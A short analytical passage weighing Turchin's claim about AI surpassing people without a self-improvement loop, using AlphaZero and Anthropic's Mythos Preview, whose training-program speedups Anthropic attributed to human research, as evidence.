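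Recent experience supports a limited version of Turchin's claim. AlphaZero surpassed people at board games, and Mythos Preview far outdoes them at speeding up a training program. Anthropic concluded that the gains it could explain in Mythos Preview came from human research, so the model is fairly good evidence that AI can exceed people at some valuable work without much help from a self-improvement loop. It is not evidence that AI could exceed them at everything that way. Later models will be a poorer test of the claim, because AI is doing more and more of the work to build them.
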